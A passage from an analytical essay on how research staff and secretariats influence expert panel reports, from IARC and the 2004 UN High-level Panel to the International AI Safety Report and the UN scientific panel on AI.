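The new rules describe the staff's role in more detail but do not reduce it much. Staff review drafts before and during the meeting, may still draft text when the chairs ask, and check the final copy. When the group decides on a classification, staff may only explain the rules.

The agency did not accept the case for publishing drafts or a record of changes. The 2019 Preamble states that working papers and later revisions are "not released" because they could give a misleading impression of the consensus. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, complained that the agency still had no independent outside review of its monographs. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) called the existing process more rigorous than peer review at a typical journal, but the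 reviewers it described were all members of the same working group.

In July 2026, IARC's website still listed the January 2019 version of the Preamble as current. Monographs that follow it should make it easier to see why a study was left out. But they don't have to show that a calculation was added after the first draft, or whether a working group member or an IARC employee wrote it.

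## A panel of generalists with a research staff: the UN High-level Panel on Threats, 2003 to 2004

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, created the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change in November 2003, when the invasion of Iraq had badly damaged the UN's standing. He asked it to assess the threats to international peace and recommend how to meet them. It was a political commission rather than a scientific panel, and most of its 16 members had been ministers, diplomats or senior officials, but they had to take positions on biological weapons, nuclear fuel and infectious disease. Few of them could have checked a claim about smallpox or enriched uranium for themselves, whereas the scientists who met in Lyon to review glyphosate could redo a calculation when they doubted the original investigators. The panel's experience is therefore some of the best available evidence on how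 members deal with staff work they are poorly equipped to check.

Gareth Evans (2013), in *Commission Diplomacy*, counts more than thirty commissions of this type since the late 1980s, with over five hundred members in total. Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, sat on the High-level Panel and has been involved in five others. He explains that a temporary body has one chance to win attention, so its sponsors recruit people who are already famous. The best-known commissions of the 1980s also set the pattern of giving members a full-time secretariat and a research budget.

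### Sixteen members and eleven staff

The panel's report, *A more secure world* (United Nations, 2004), lists four former prime ministers among the members, including the chair, Anand Panyarachun of Thailand. The members also included two retired generals and several former foreign ministers and ambassadors. Some members had experience in health. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, was a physician who had run WHO from 1998 to 2003, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Nafis Sadik of Pakistan, also a physician, was Annan's special envoy for HIV/AIDS in Asia.

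The secretariat had 11 people. Its research director was Stephen Stedman, a Stanford University political scientist who specialised in civil wars and mediation. Stedman also led a group of 30 scholars who wrote working papers for the panel's members, according to Stanford Magazine's *Behind the Scenes at the U.N.* (2005). Many came from Stanford. *University Scholars Play Prominent Role in Charting Reforms for United Nations*, an article from CISAC, the Stanford security centre where Stedman worked, names colleagues who advised on terrorism, civil wars, the environment and biological weapons. "There is an immense amount of Stanford influence in the report," Stedman told the centre.

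The panel held six three-day meetings. Between them, governments, universities and foundations held dozens of consultations and workshops on its behalf, from Rio de Janeiro to Hangzhou. Stedman's staff helped decide the issues and format of the roundtables that one American foundation ran for the panel, according to the Stanley Center's *Capturing the 21st Century*. Members heard many outside views, but often on questions that staff had helped choose.

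### The August draft

The research team wrote the first full draft in August 2004, in offices that CISAC lent them. By then the panel's members had met for twelve days and had six days left, over two meetings. The finished report contains 101 recommendations, so settling all of them in those six days would have meant about 17 a day. But the members had already discussed many of the subjects, and could presumably comment in writing as well.

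Stedman told CISAC that an academic presents findings and defends them, whereas he had to change his language to meet the concerns of 16 people who could push back, reject his work or accept it. He said he had expected to spend 80 per cent of his time on research and writing and 20 per cent on consultation and negotiation, but the proportions were reversed. If that is right, his deputy, Bruce Jones, and the other researchers probably did a good deal of the drafting.

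The people involved were open about the staff's part in the writing. In his letter to Annan, the chair thanked Stedman, the panel's secretary Loraine Rickard-Martin and their staff for "hard work and intellectual contributions", without which there would have been no report. *Stephen J. Stedman*, a biography from Stanford's CISAC, calls him "a principal drafter". Stedman said that the report belonged to the panel, but he also told Stanford Magazine that 191 governments would have to respond to "what we've written".

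João Clemente Baena Soares, a Brazilian diplomat on the panel, was less happy with the result. In *As Nações Unidas diante das ameaças, dos desafios, das mudanças* (2005), he observes that members from the North and the South saw things differently and that deciding by consensus often hides such differences. He sees the influence of "Anglo-Saxon" thinking in the report, above all in its descriptive parts, but grants that it also reflects the concerns of developing countries. Stedman, by contrast, said that members had listened to arguments and changed their minds, and that the report had avoided the lowest common denominator.

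Both men had reasons for their views. Stedman had just become Annan's special adviser to promote the recommendations, which would be easier if governments believed that 16 eminent people had been persuaded of them. Baena Soares had lost several arguments. But his remark about the descriptive parts fits Stedman's about Stanford, since members who are short of time usually argue about recommendations first and leave the background chapters alone.

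### Biological security

Stedman told Stanford Magazine that one of his early goals was to make members more aware of biological security. He made Christopher Chyba, a co-director of CISAC, one of the first people to brief them. Chyba had been a security adviser in the Clinton White House, and his scientific speciality was astrobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth. Stedman said that by the end of the session the members "sure did understand where we are". In April 2004 the US National Academies of Sciences and two foundations held a workshop on biological security for the panel in Washington.

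Biological threats feature prominently in the final report. The panel warned that genetic engineering could produce "designer bugs" that resist vaccines and antibiotics. It urged governments to resume talks on verifying the treaty that bans biological weapons, and to negotiate a further agreement to classify dangerous agents and set binding standards for exporting them. It also called for a major programme to rebuild public health systems in developing countries, partly as a defence against bioterrorism.

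The panel's most unusual proposal linked health to security by having WHO's Director-General keep the Security Council informed, through the Secretary-General, during any suspicious or overwhelming outbreak. The panel said the Council should be ready to make countries give WHO's investigators better access and, if a state could not quarantine large numbers of people, to support international help with a cordon. Annan singled out biological security in his foreword. In 2005 he pledged to alert the Council to overwhelming outbreaks himself, according to *Biosecurity Reconsidered*.

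Stedman had a goal, chose the expert who briefed the members early on, and got a text that served the goal. Even so, the members might have written something similar with other staff. *Biosecurity Reconsidered* recounts how the anthrax letters of 2001, SARS and the return of avian influenza in 2003 had already made disease a matter of national security. Brundtland had led WHO through the SARS outbreak, which the report presents as a success for international cooperation. The idea of linking WHO's head to the Security Council could as easily have come from her as from the research staff. Stedman's statement of his goal also dates from after the report, when he knew how the subject had fared.

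The paragraph on the biological threat itself did not get a very critical reading. It describes ricin, a poison made from castor beans, and then warns that "similar materials" could be used to cause outbreaks of infectious disease as deadly as a nuclear explosion. Ricin cannot cause an outbreak, because it is a toxin and does not spread from person to person. A microbiologist would have separated the two points, but the confusion remained even though two of the 16 members were physicians. The paragraph also estimates that, on worst-case assumptions, one gram of weaponised smallpox could kill between 100,000 and a million people. It gives no source, so a member who doubted the figure would have had to ask the staff about it.

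### Seats on the Security Council

Panel members needed no briefing on who should sit on the Security Council, a question governments had argued about for years. Five of the Council's 15 seats are permanent and have a veto. In July 2004, Global Policy Forum carried a report that the panel had reached an "overwhelming consensus" on adding a tier of seven or eight "semi-permanent" members with renewable terms of four or five years. If the report was accurate, members had largely settled the question before Stedman's team began the August draft.

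The published text nevertheless offers two models, each with 24 seats. Model A adds six permanent seats without a veto and three ordinary two-year seats. Model B adds eight renewable four-year seats and one two-year seat, and is close to the plan reported in July.

The people involved explain the change differently. The chair's letter attributes it to disagreement among the members, with some strongly favoring one model and others the other. Baena Soares, who supported Model A, also says they could not agree. In *Interview with Lord Hannay, 10 years on from the High-Level Panel* (Richardson, 2014), David Hannay, a former British ambassador to the UN, says Annan had hoped for a single proposal. According to Hannay, when word leaked that the panel was likely to propose semi-permanent seats, Annan came under pressure to include new permanent seats as well, so he asked the panel for two proposals.

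Both explanations can be true. A panel with a large majority for one plan can still have a determined minority, and Annan's request gave the minority's plan equal prominence. Hannay was speaking ten years later and thought the second model had made reform even less likely, so he had some reason to blame someone outside the panel for it. But his account also explains the July report, which the chair's letter does not. It suggests that the decisive intervention came from Annan, who had commissioned the report, rather than from the staff or most of the members.

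The outside academics did influence the two models, which both divide the seats among four regions, including "Americas". Latin American countries normally stand for election in a group of their own, and the new region would have put them together with the United States and Canada. Baena Soares attributes this proposal to the "academic advisers" and calls it outlandish. He and Enrique Iglesias of Uruguay, the other Latin American member, opposed it. The regions stayed in, but in the text, which Global Policy Forum reproduces, the panel makes no recommendation about changing the groups for general UN purposes and notes that some members, "in particular our Latin American colleagues", preferred to keep the current ones. This is a rare case in which a member's memoir and a published text together document an adviser's idea, the objection to it and the compromise.

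### Rules for using force

Evans joined the High-level Panel with firm views on military force. In 2001 he had co-chaired a commission that proposed the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries should act when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. The commission's report came out just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which diverted attention from it. Evans believes the proposal would have been forgotten if he had not joined the panel, where he could promote it from inside.

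The panel adopted the principle of the responsibility to protect. It also proposed five tests for the Security Council to apply before authorising force: whether the threat is serious enough, the purpose is proper, force is a last resort, the means are proportionate and action is likely to do less harm than inaction. Evans's earlier commission had set out very similar tests. In 2005 a summit of world leaders unanimously endorsed the principle, which surprised Hannay, but the summit gave the tests little consideration.

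Staff still had to help find wording on the use of force that 16 people from rival powers could sign. Foundations and the Swiss government held workshops for the panel on this subject and on the right of self-defence. The report accepts that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, and leaves more distant threats to the Security Council. On Iraq, it only lists three conflicting opinions about what the war had shown about the Council. Stedman told Stanford Magazine that the panel "did not consider the war in Iraq". This is true of the war's legality, but the panel did consider the argument the war had caused.

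Panel members did not always win support for the causes they championed. Satish Nambiar, an Indian general who had commanded UN troops in the former Yugoslavia, wanted the UN to have a standing military force, but according to Hannay, the other members thought this was not possible.

### Where members knew least

Staff are likely to have the most influence on the subjects that members know least about, and biological security broadly fits this pattern. Staff promoted the subject, most members had no background in it, and none of them is known to have objected to the result. If the briefings were sound, deferring to them may also have been sensible, as the model of advice to uninformed members implies.

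Nuclear fuel was just as technical, but one member did resist the panel's proposals on it. The panel proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guarantee supplies of fuel for civilian reactors, and that governments voluntarily stop building new plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel while they negotiated this arrangement. Baena Soares refused to join the consensus on either point and wrote to Annan and the IAEA's director to explain why. He thought the agency could not guarantee a commercial contract between a company and a government. He also thought the moratorium used security as a justification for protecting the business of the four or five companies that sold nuclear fuel, all from industrialised countries.

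Baena Soares was a career diplomat, and his objections were commercial and political. Brazil was building an enrichment plant at the time. Both recommendations stayed in the report, in paragraphs that do not mention his dissent. The chair's letter specifies only the disagreement about the Security Council. Baena Soares remembers talk of a moratorium of ten or fifteen years, but the published text has only "time-limited", so somebody may have softened it.

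The academics' idea of regional groups also fits the expectation poorly, but for the opposite reason, because it entered the text on the subject that members knew best. Members used their knowledge to limit its effect and put an objection on record.

In these few examples, resistance depended less on how much members knew than on whether they, or their countries, had something to lose. Staff met less resistance on bioterrorism, which no member had an interest in defending, than on enrichment. Governments treated the biodiversity secretariat's drafts in much the same way, rewriting them on contested issues and often leaving them alone on technical ones. Any panel of generalists can therefore miss a mistake about a subject like ricin, because members notice the paragraphs that affect their interests and such a mistake harms none of them in particular.

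Stedman, Hannay, Evans and Baena Soares each describe the episodes they cared about, and none quotes the August draft. Without that draft and the members' dated comments, it is impossible to say who first proposed the link between WHO and the Security Council, or how much of the biological text the members changed. Success with the members did not carry over to governments. Hannay told Richardson that governments had dropped all the recommendations on weapons of mass destruction "in the wastepaper basket".

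### The pandemic panel of 2020 to 2021

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had a similar structure but more members who knew the subject. WHO's member states asked for a review of the response to COVID-19 in May 2020, and the WHO Director-General chose two former heads of government to lead it, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. The two leaders picked the other 11 members. At least four were physicians, including Joanne Liu, who had led Médecins Sans Frontières during the West African Ebola epidemic, and Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese lung specialist known for his work on SARS. Others were former politicians, such as David Miliband and Ernesto Zedillo.

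The panel had its own secretariat, led by Anders Nordström, a Swedish physician and former acting head of WHO. His background gave the staff expertise in health, but also a past connection to the organisation under review. The panel still criticised WHO, concluding that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared one.

The panel also proposed a council of heads of state and government to keep attention on pandemic threats. The High-level Panel had wanted outbreaks to reach the Security Council for much the same reason. The later panel had more doctors and a different staff, so its similar idea is slight evidence against crediting the 2004 proposal to Stedman's influence, although by 2021 a pandemic had shown the need for such attention.

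The pandemic panel published background papers with its report, including a detailed chronology of the first months, so readers can compare what the secretariat and outside researchers gave the members with what the members signed. But readers cannot see which passages a physician on the panel corrected, or which ones the former politicians accepted without checking.

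## The International AI Safety Report: an appointed writing team under one chair

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, picks its writers and makes the final decisions on the text. Governments nominate experts to comment on drafts, but these experts can't refuse to sign what the writers produce. Members of the UN's High-level Panel could do so with the text their research staff wrote.

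The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The countries at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to support a shared scientific report. Britain commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, and the second full edition came out in February 2026.

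### The rules of February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. Bengio, as chair, has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints senior advisers to support the writers. Each country from the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the UN, the EU and the OECD now have one nominee each. The panel must meet at least twice during each report. Bengio leads the writing team and also chairs these meetings, where panel members criticise the team's text.

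The secretariat handles recruiting the writers and advises the chair on whom to choose. It convenes the panel, collates the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. Like the staff of the imaginary microplastics panel, it could filter objections by passing on only a digest of the nominees' comments, and the rules don't specify whether the writers see every comment in full. But the writers are specialists, so they are more likely than a panel of generalists to notice when a digest misses the point of an objection.

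When nominees disagree about the text, the chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they can't find it, the chair decides. Nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Nobody votes, so nominees can't reject the draft the way voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model could reject a proposal. A nominee who dislikes the draft can only record a dissent or hope that their government will withdraw its support.

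The UK government said that good practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the principles. Like the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Report summarises published research and recommends no policies, but no government approves any part of it.

The procedures applied only to the interim report and the first full edition, and the UK government intended to review them before any further reports. It published them on its page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which records one change since then, a new list of panel members in July 2025. The second edition therefore probably followed the same procedures, unless the chair and the panel agreed new ones without publishing them there.

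### Writers, advisers and nominees

The table compares the contributor lists in the report's three main versions: the interim report (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio 2024), the first full edition (*International AI Safety Report*, Bengio 2025), and the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026).

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
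| Experts, by the report's own count | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Writers, including those who led the writing | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Countries and organisations with a nominee | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Named secretariat staff in the UK | None | 8 | 9 |
| Named secretariat staff at Mila, Montreal | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The 2026 edition had 33 writers: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other members of the writing group. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, who lists himself as independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French computer science institute. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The other five were at Mila, the research institute in Montreal where Bengio works.

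The expert totals quoted for the report include people who only gave advice. The 96 experts of January 2025 were the chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 nominees, so fewer than a third of them wrote the report. The launch announcement for the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes it as "authored by" more than 100 experts. *International AI Safety Report Released, Warning of Growing Global Governance Gaps*, from CEPIS, a European association of computing societies, also says that governments and international organisations nominated all of them. According to the report itself, however, a team of just over 30 wrote it, and Bengio chose them.

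### Are the writers staff?

The chair appoints the writers to gather evidence and write, and they do not sit on the nominated panel, so they formally fit the description of research staff. Research staff normally write for panel members who then take responsibility for the result, but responsibility for this report lies with the chair, Bengio, and not with the nominees. Since October 2025 the contributor pages have stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The rules give the writers shared public credit.

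The writers are therefore closer to the IPCC's lead authors than to its technical support units. The nominees resemble the IPCC's government reviewers, except that they have no right to approve a summary. The 14 people in the secretariat are the report's staff in the ordinary sense.

The comparison with a support unit fits some writers better than others. The nine lead writers, chapter leads and core writers of the 2026 edition also worked on both updates in the autumn of 2025, so they look like a standing team that spent a good part of a year on the project. The other 24 seem more like outside contributors. Some specialise in a single subject. Cameron Jones, for example, studies whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation.

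Bengio and colleagues write of the report that the team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion over its content". This describes the team's independence from governments, not how it resolves internal disputes, where the rules favour the chair. Only nominees have the right to a dissenting note. A writer who loses an argument with Bengio can accept the result or ask to have her name removed.

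Readers also cannot easily tell whose judgement a disputed sentence expresses. Until 2026 the report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments behind it. The second edition softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Yet the same paragraph gives Bengio ultimate responsibility for the report.

### Pay and time

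The rules and contributor pages don't show who was paid, how much, or for how many hours, and they include no budget. The secretariat's members presumably draw salaries from the British government and Mila. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first two versions, held a post at Mila at the time. He and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of those versions, then advised Bengio during the planning of the 2026 edition. From July 2025 they were "consultants to the Report team", which suggests a contract. Clare named no employer that could have lent his time, so somebody probably paid him for the work.

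A writer who depends on the project for income may find it harder to argue with the chair or displease the host. The rules call for transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The contributor pages only partly provide this, because they list writers' affiliations but not who funds their employers or whether Britain paid them.

### How six subjects lost their sections

The largest known change to the report's content is the narrower scope of the 2026 edition, which concentrates on "emerging risks", defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of issues that the 2025 edition covered and the new one does not. The contents pages show that market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research also lost their sections.

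This reversed an earlier plan. In the interim report, Bengio promised that the next version would deal more thoroughly with the environment and the global "AI divide". Coverage of the environment grew from about a page to about eleven in the January 2025 report, but the report a year later had no section on it.

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the scope was narrowed because rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The report also cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments emphasised risks at the frontier of AI. The declaration also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported the old scope equally well.

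Whoever set the report's new scope had to judge which risks were emerging. They kept effects on jobs and left out environmental effects, although the report describes hundreds of billions of dollars of planned investment in data centres, whose energy use depends on how fast frontier AI advances.

The rules gave Bengio the decision. He writes that it followed "extensive consultation" but does not say who took part. The planning phase ran from February to July 2025. The first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) lists Privitera and Mindermann as "Interim Lead" for 2026. The two probably worked out the options with him before some of the eventual writers had joined. Nominees may also have had a say, though not all of them, since Australia had no nominee at the start of July.

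The team changed along with the scope. Only 13 of the 30 people who had written or led the January 2025 edition returned as writers. Those who did not return include Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use, and Deborah Raji, known for audits that exposed racial and gender bias in face recognition. Perhaps Bengio no longer needed their expertise once he had dropped the subjects. Or they may have left for other reasons, and their absence may have made the subjects easier to drop.

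The report leaves out at least one subject that concerned its chair. On the day of the launch, he complained in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that people pay too little attention to how AI could create or preserve monopolies, yet the new edition no longer had a section on market concentration. This is evidence against the idea that he filled the report with whatever worried him most, although he may have thought another body should cover the subject.

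### Updates between editions

The report moved to shorter updates because AI was developing faster than the team could publish. The team finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI released early results for a model called o3, which did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note as chair explaining the results. He admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach, and warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks. The note is one of the few passages on the science that readers can attribute to a particular person.

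The two updates in October and November 2025 made this improvised practice routine. In his foreword to the first, Bengio wrote that significant changes could occur within months or even weeks, too quickly for a yearly publication. An opinion piece by the report's authors, quoted in Transformer, made the same case. The 2024 rules had not provided for updates, and neither explanation makes clear whether the nominees asked for them or only heard about them.

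Each update had a smaller team than a full edition. Eighteen people wrote or led the first, on capabilities and their implications for risk. Thirteen did so for the second, in which Bengio and colleagues covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both include the usual statement that the panel gave technical feedback, but neither includes how long nominees had to read the drafts. If the updates are meant to report changes within weeks, nominees with other jobs will have less time to find mistakes, and the core team's first draft is more likely to remain unchanged.

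### One nominee's objections

The interim report contains a page headed "Differing views", with two notes. Both came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked at the research funder Science Foundation Ireland.

His first objection was that the tone was "excessively negative". The report noted that AI's future was not predetermined, but he thought its language might still lead policymakers to think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and so weaken its effect on them. In his second note, he asked that later versions assess generative AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information, and include regulation as well as technical remedies. He also considered the lack of discussion of human rights assessments a significant omission.

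The next edition may have been responding to the complaint about tone when it added, in its introductory pages, that AI makes people and organisations more effective most of the time, in most applications. The report later moved away from his position on the second complaint, at least in part. The 2026 edition covers manipulation and human autonomy, but it leaves wider concerns about human rights, fairness and privacy to other assessments.

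Neither full edition lists a section of differing views in its contents, though a footnote would also satisfy the rules. The nominees may have been content, won the changes they wanted, or seen little point in objecting publicly. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, nominees are also meant to promote the findings in their own countries, which is awkward for someone who has just published a dissent.

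### What happened to the comments

Official descriptions of the panel's role differ. The UK government wrote that the panel "oversaw" the work on the interim report, which suggests more authority than the rules allow. In that report, Bengio thanked the panel for shaping the scope and then commenting on the full draft. By late 2025, the panel was described as having given "technical feedback only".

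The 2026 edition describes the review in more detail. Outside specialists read early drafts. The nominees, the senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society then read a consolidated draft, and the writers and the chair incorporated their feedback "where appropriate". This account comes from the writers. The main evidence from reviewers is Seoighe's two notes, which record what he had failed to change by May 2024 but not what he or anyone else succeeded in changing.

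Under the AI report's rules, the process should be "open and publicly known", but no one has to publish reviewers' comments. Without a public record like the IPCC's, an outsider can't tell whether the writers mostly accepted criticism, or whether an official from a small country got the same hearing as a famous computer scientist. Any difference in treatment could be considerable, because about half the nominees in January 2025 worked for governments or international organisations. Some of them had technical training, but others would have depended on the writers' reading of the evidence.

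### Complaints about the team

In August 2024, a few months after the interim report, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy institute, proposed a successor with "greater global inclusion", a wider range of sources and a permanent home. The contributor lists give some support to the call for inclusion. The 2026 report had 33 writers, and nearly all those with a named employer worked in Europe or North America. The clearest exception was Kwan Yee Ng of Beijing-based Concordia AI. By contrast, at least 17 of the 29 countries with a nominee are outside Europe and North America. Much of the report's geographical breadth therefore comes from people who comment on it. An employer's location is an imperfect guide to a writer's background, since someone at a British university may have grown up and trained elsewhere.

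Another possible source of bias is that around ten of the 33 writers came from small organisations that focus on advanced AI and its risks, such as SaferAI, Forethought and Apollo Research. *Research Fellow*, a recruitment page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that its alumni have held leadership roles on the report. People who choose to work on AI risk probably take it more seriously than the average computer scientist. They also know the literature best, so a report on the subject would be hard to write without them.

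These connections extend to the review. The 2026 edition thanks 30 civil society organisations as reviewers, and five of them also employed one of the writers. SaferAI employed a chapter lead. The reviewer and the writer were presumably different people, but an organisation is unlikely to be the harshest critic of a chapter by its own employee. The Carnegie Endowment, one of the five, has supplied a writer and a senior adviser since it published its criticism.

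Bengio brought in people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which attacks exaggerated claims about AI. The interim report's executive summary said that some experts considered a slowdown by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Describing both camps in the text may help a minority opinion more than a note at the back would.

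The role of companies also changed. For the interim report, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, while acknowledging that companies did much of the relevant research. He could not apply this rule to governments' nominees, and Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Bengio then invited companies and civil society to submit evidence. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the next, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No AI developer supplied a writer in 2026. The report noted that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser who took a job at Meta, had contributed before she joined the company.

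The chair has stated his opinions publicly. Speaking as a researcher and not for the report, he told Transformer that an international agreement on AI would be in countries' rational interest. He also said that slow progress in controlling the risks left it to policymakers to act. Readers who know his views can allow for them, as the members in Crawford and Sobel's model allow for a known bias, but they know much less about the views of the people who drafted each chapter.

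### The British host

The British government commissioned the report, owns the copyright and provides most of the secretariat. Its technology department published the first full edition in its own research series, and the department's chief scientific adviser was also the British nominee on the panel. Understandably, outsiders sometimes mistake the report for a British one. Ali calls it a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, an article for the university where Narayanan and Kapoor work.

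The AI Safety Institute, which housed the secretariat, was also one of five British organisations thanked in the interim report for their comments. Bengio conceded at the time that he had consulted only "a very limited set of civil society organisations" because of the short deadline. Later editions drew on reviewers from many more countries.

In reply to doubts about independence, Bengio has written that it was important to him that the British government agreed to the writers' "complete independence". Outsiders cannot easily verify such an agreement, but he was well placed to enforce it, because the report's credibility rests largely on his reputation and his public resignation would have badly embarrassed the government.

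None of the published versions contains evidence that officials altered a finding. Any influence the host had more likely came through its advice on whom to recruit and what policymakers would find useful. In 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the report narrowed its scope. The narrower report still has sections on jobs and human autonomy, which a government interested mainly in security would have had little reason to keep, so the two changes may be unrelated.

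### The United States leaves the panel

The United States had a nominee in January 2025, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, but none a year later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 nations with a nominee, one fewer than before. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentator's blog, the United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, and Bengio confirmed this. The blog condemned the decision.

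The report lost the endorsement of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, but the writing continued. Nine of the 33 writers held posts at American universities, and American companies continued to review the drafts. The AI report avoided the kind of disruption that hit the IPCC's Working Group III because the United States had supplied a nominee but not the staff. A British withdrawal would be far more damaging because Britain supplies the staff.

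### A third edition

The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home", and named Bengio as chair for 2025 only. The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, said in a UK government press release that the work must continue in the long term. In February 2026 the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute.

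The Carnegie Endowment had considered three possible hosts for the report and found a weakness in each. The network of national AI safety institutes was the logical successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had a good record with similar work, but its membership was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, had fewer geopolitical complications but weaker funding. The UN was a fourth option, but the Carnegie Endowment wanted it to host a broader assessment of AI, and feared that if one organisation ran both, the report on advanced AI would be slower, less focused and less independent.

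No one seemed to have publicly announced a third edition, its chair or a new host by early December 2026. If the team keeps publishing yearly, the next report is due in early 2027. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, so he may not have time for both. The 2024 rules give the chair the final say over scope, writers and wording, so a successor could replace the whole team and restore the six missing sections without the nominees' agreement.

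## The UN scientific panel on AI and its secretariat

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. On the last page, the panel lists its support staff with their tasks and employers, and a footnote explains whom the drafting staff answer to. Few expert panels are this open about their staff. Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, has the final word on the text of the International AI Safety Report, but the UN panel's 40 members are jointly responsible for theirs.

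### The Advisory Body

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts who examined how countries could cooperate on governing AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to every country. The United Nations describes the body as a policy-oriented group that advised the Secretary-General, so it resembled Annan's High-level Panel more than the scientific panel it proposed.

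The office of the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, served as the Advisory Body's secretariat. In 2025 that office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Gill heads ODET, which now coordinates the scientific panel's secretariat. The UN's summary of the Advisory Body's work does not identify who drafted the body's report. Gill's office stood to gain work from the proposal for a panel, but that is weak evidence that staff suggested the idea, because people had been calling for an "IPCC for AI" for years.

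### Negotiating who would serve the panel

Governments took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement they adopted in September 2024. They then negotiated a resolution to put them into effect. Early drafts named the UN agencies that would serve the panel, but negotiators removed the names. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August 2025, asking for support from existing UN resources.

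In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains why governments were wary. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. UN bodies that work on AI compete for shrinking donations, he writes, so they fight over mandates, lobby governments and sometimes interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted UN officials to provide only administrative and logistical support, and not to advise on the panel's procedures or the content of its reports. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET, and preferred to draw on all the UN bodies in an inter-agency working group on AI.

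Oweke knows the negotiations first-hand, but he spoke for the developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran itself. Richer countries strongly opposed this, and the developing countries lost the argument. Someone who wanted governments to guide the panel has reason to stress that UN officials were never meant to guide it instead.

Governments still left officials plenty of room to influence the panel. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution with no process for setting rules of procedure. At the IPCC, an assembly of governments decides how authors prepare reports, how they handle conflicts of interest and who approves the result. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to decide these matters themselves. Most of the panel's members do not know the UN well, and UN officials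 are best placed to tell them how it usually does things.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper revised after the first draft of the resolution in March 2025, suggested a more structured process. A committee of experts would draft the annual report, and an advisory council would review it and add footnotes. Readers could then have seen where the council disagreed with the drafters.

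According to the United Nations, Gill and ODET coordinate the secretariat, which includes people from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, and from UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. The secretariat's role is "enabling" and covers logistics, administration and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". Both ODET's leading role and the support beyond administration differ from what Oweke says governments wanted.

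The panel must ask for substantive support before it can receive any, so the decision rests with its members. But 40 unpaid members with a report due within months were always likely to ask. Once they had asked, the limit on that support depended on how much they requested and whether they could recognise help that went too far.

### Choosing forty members

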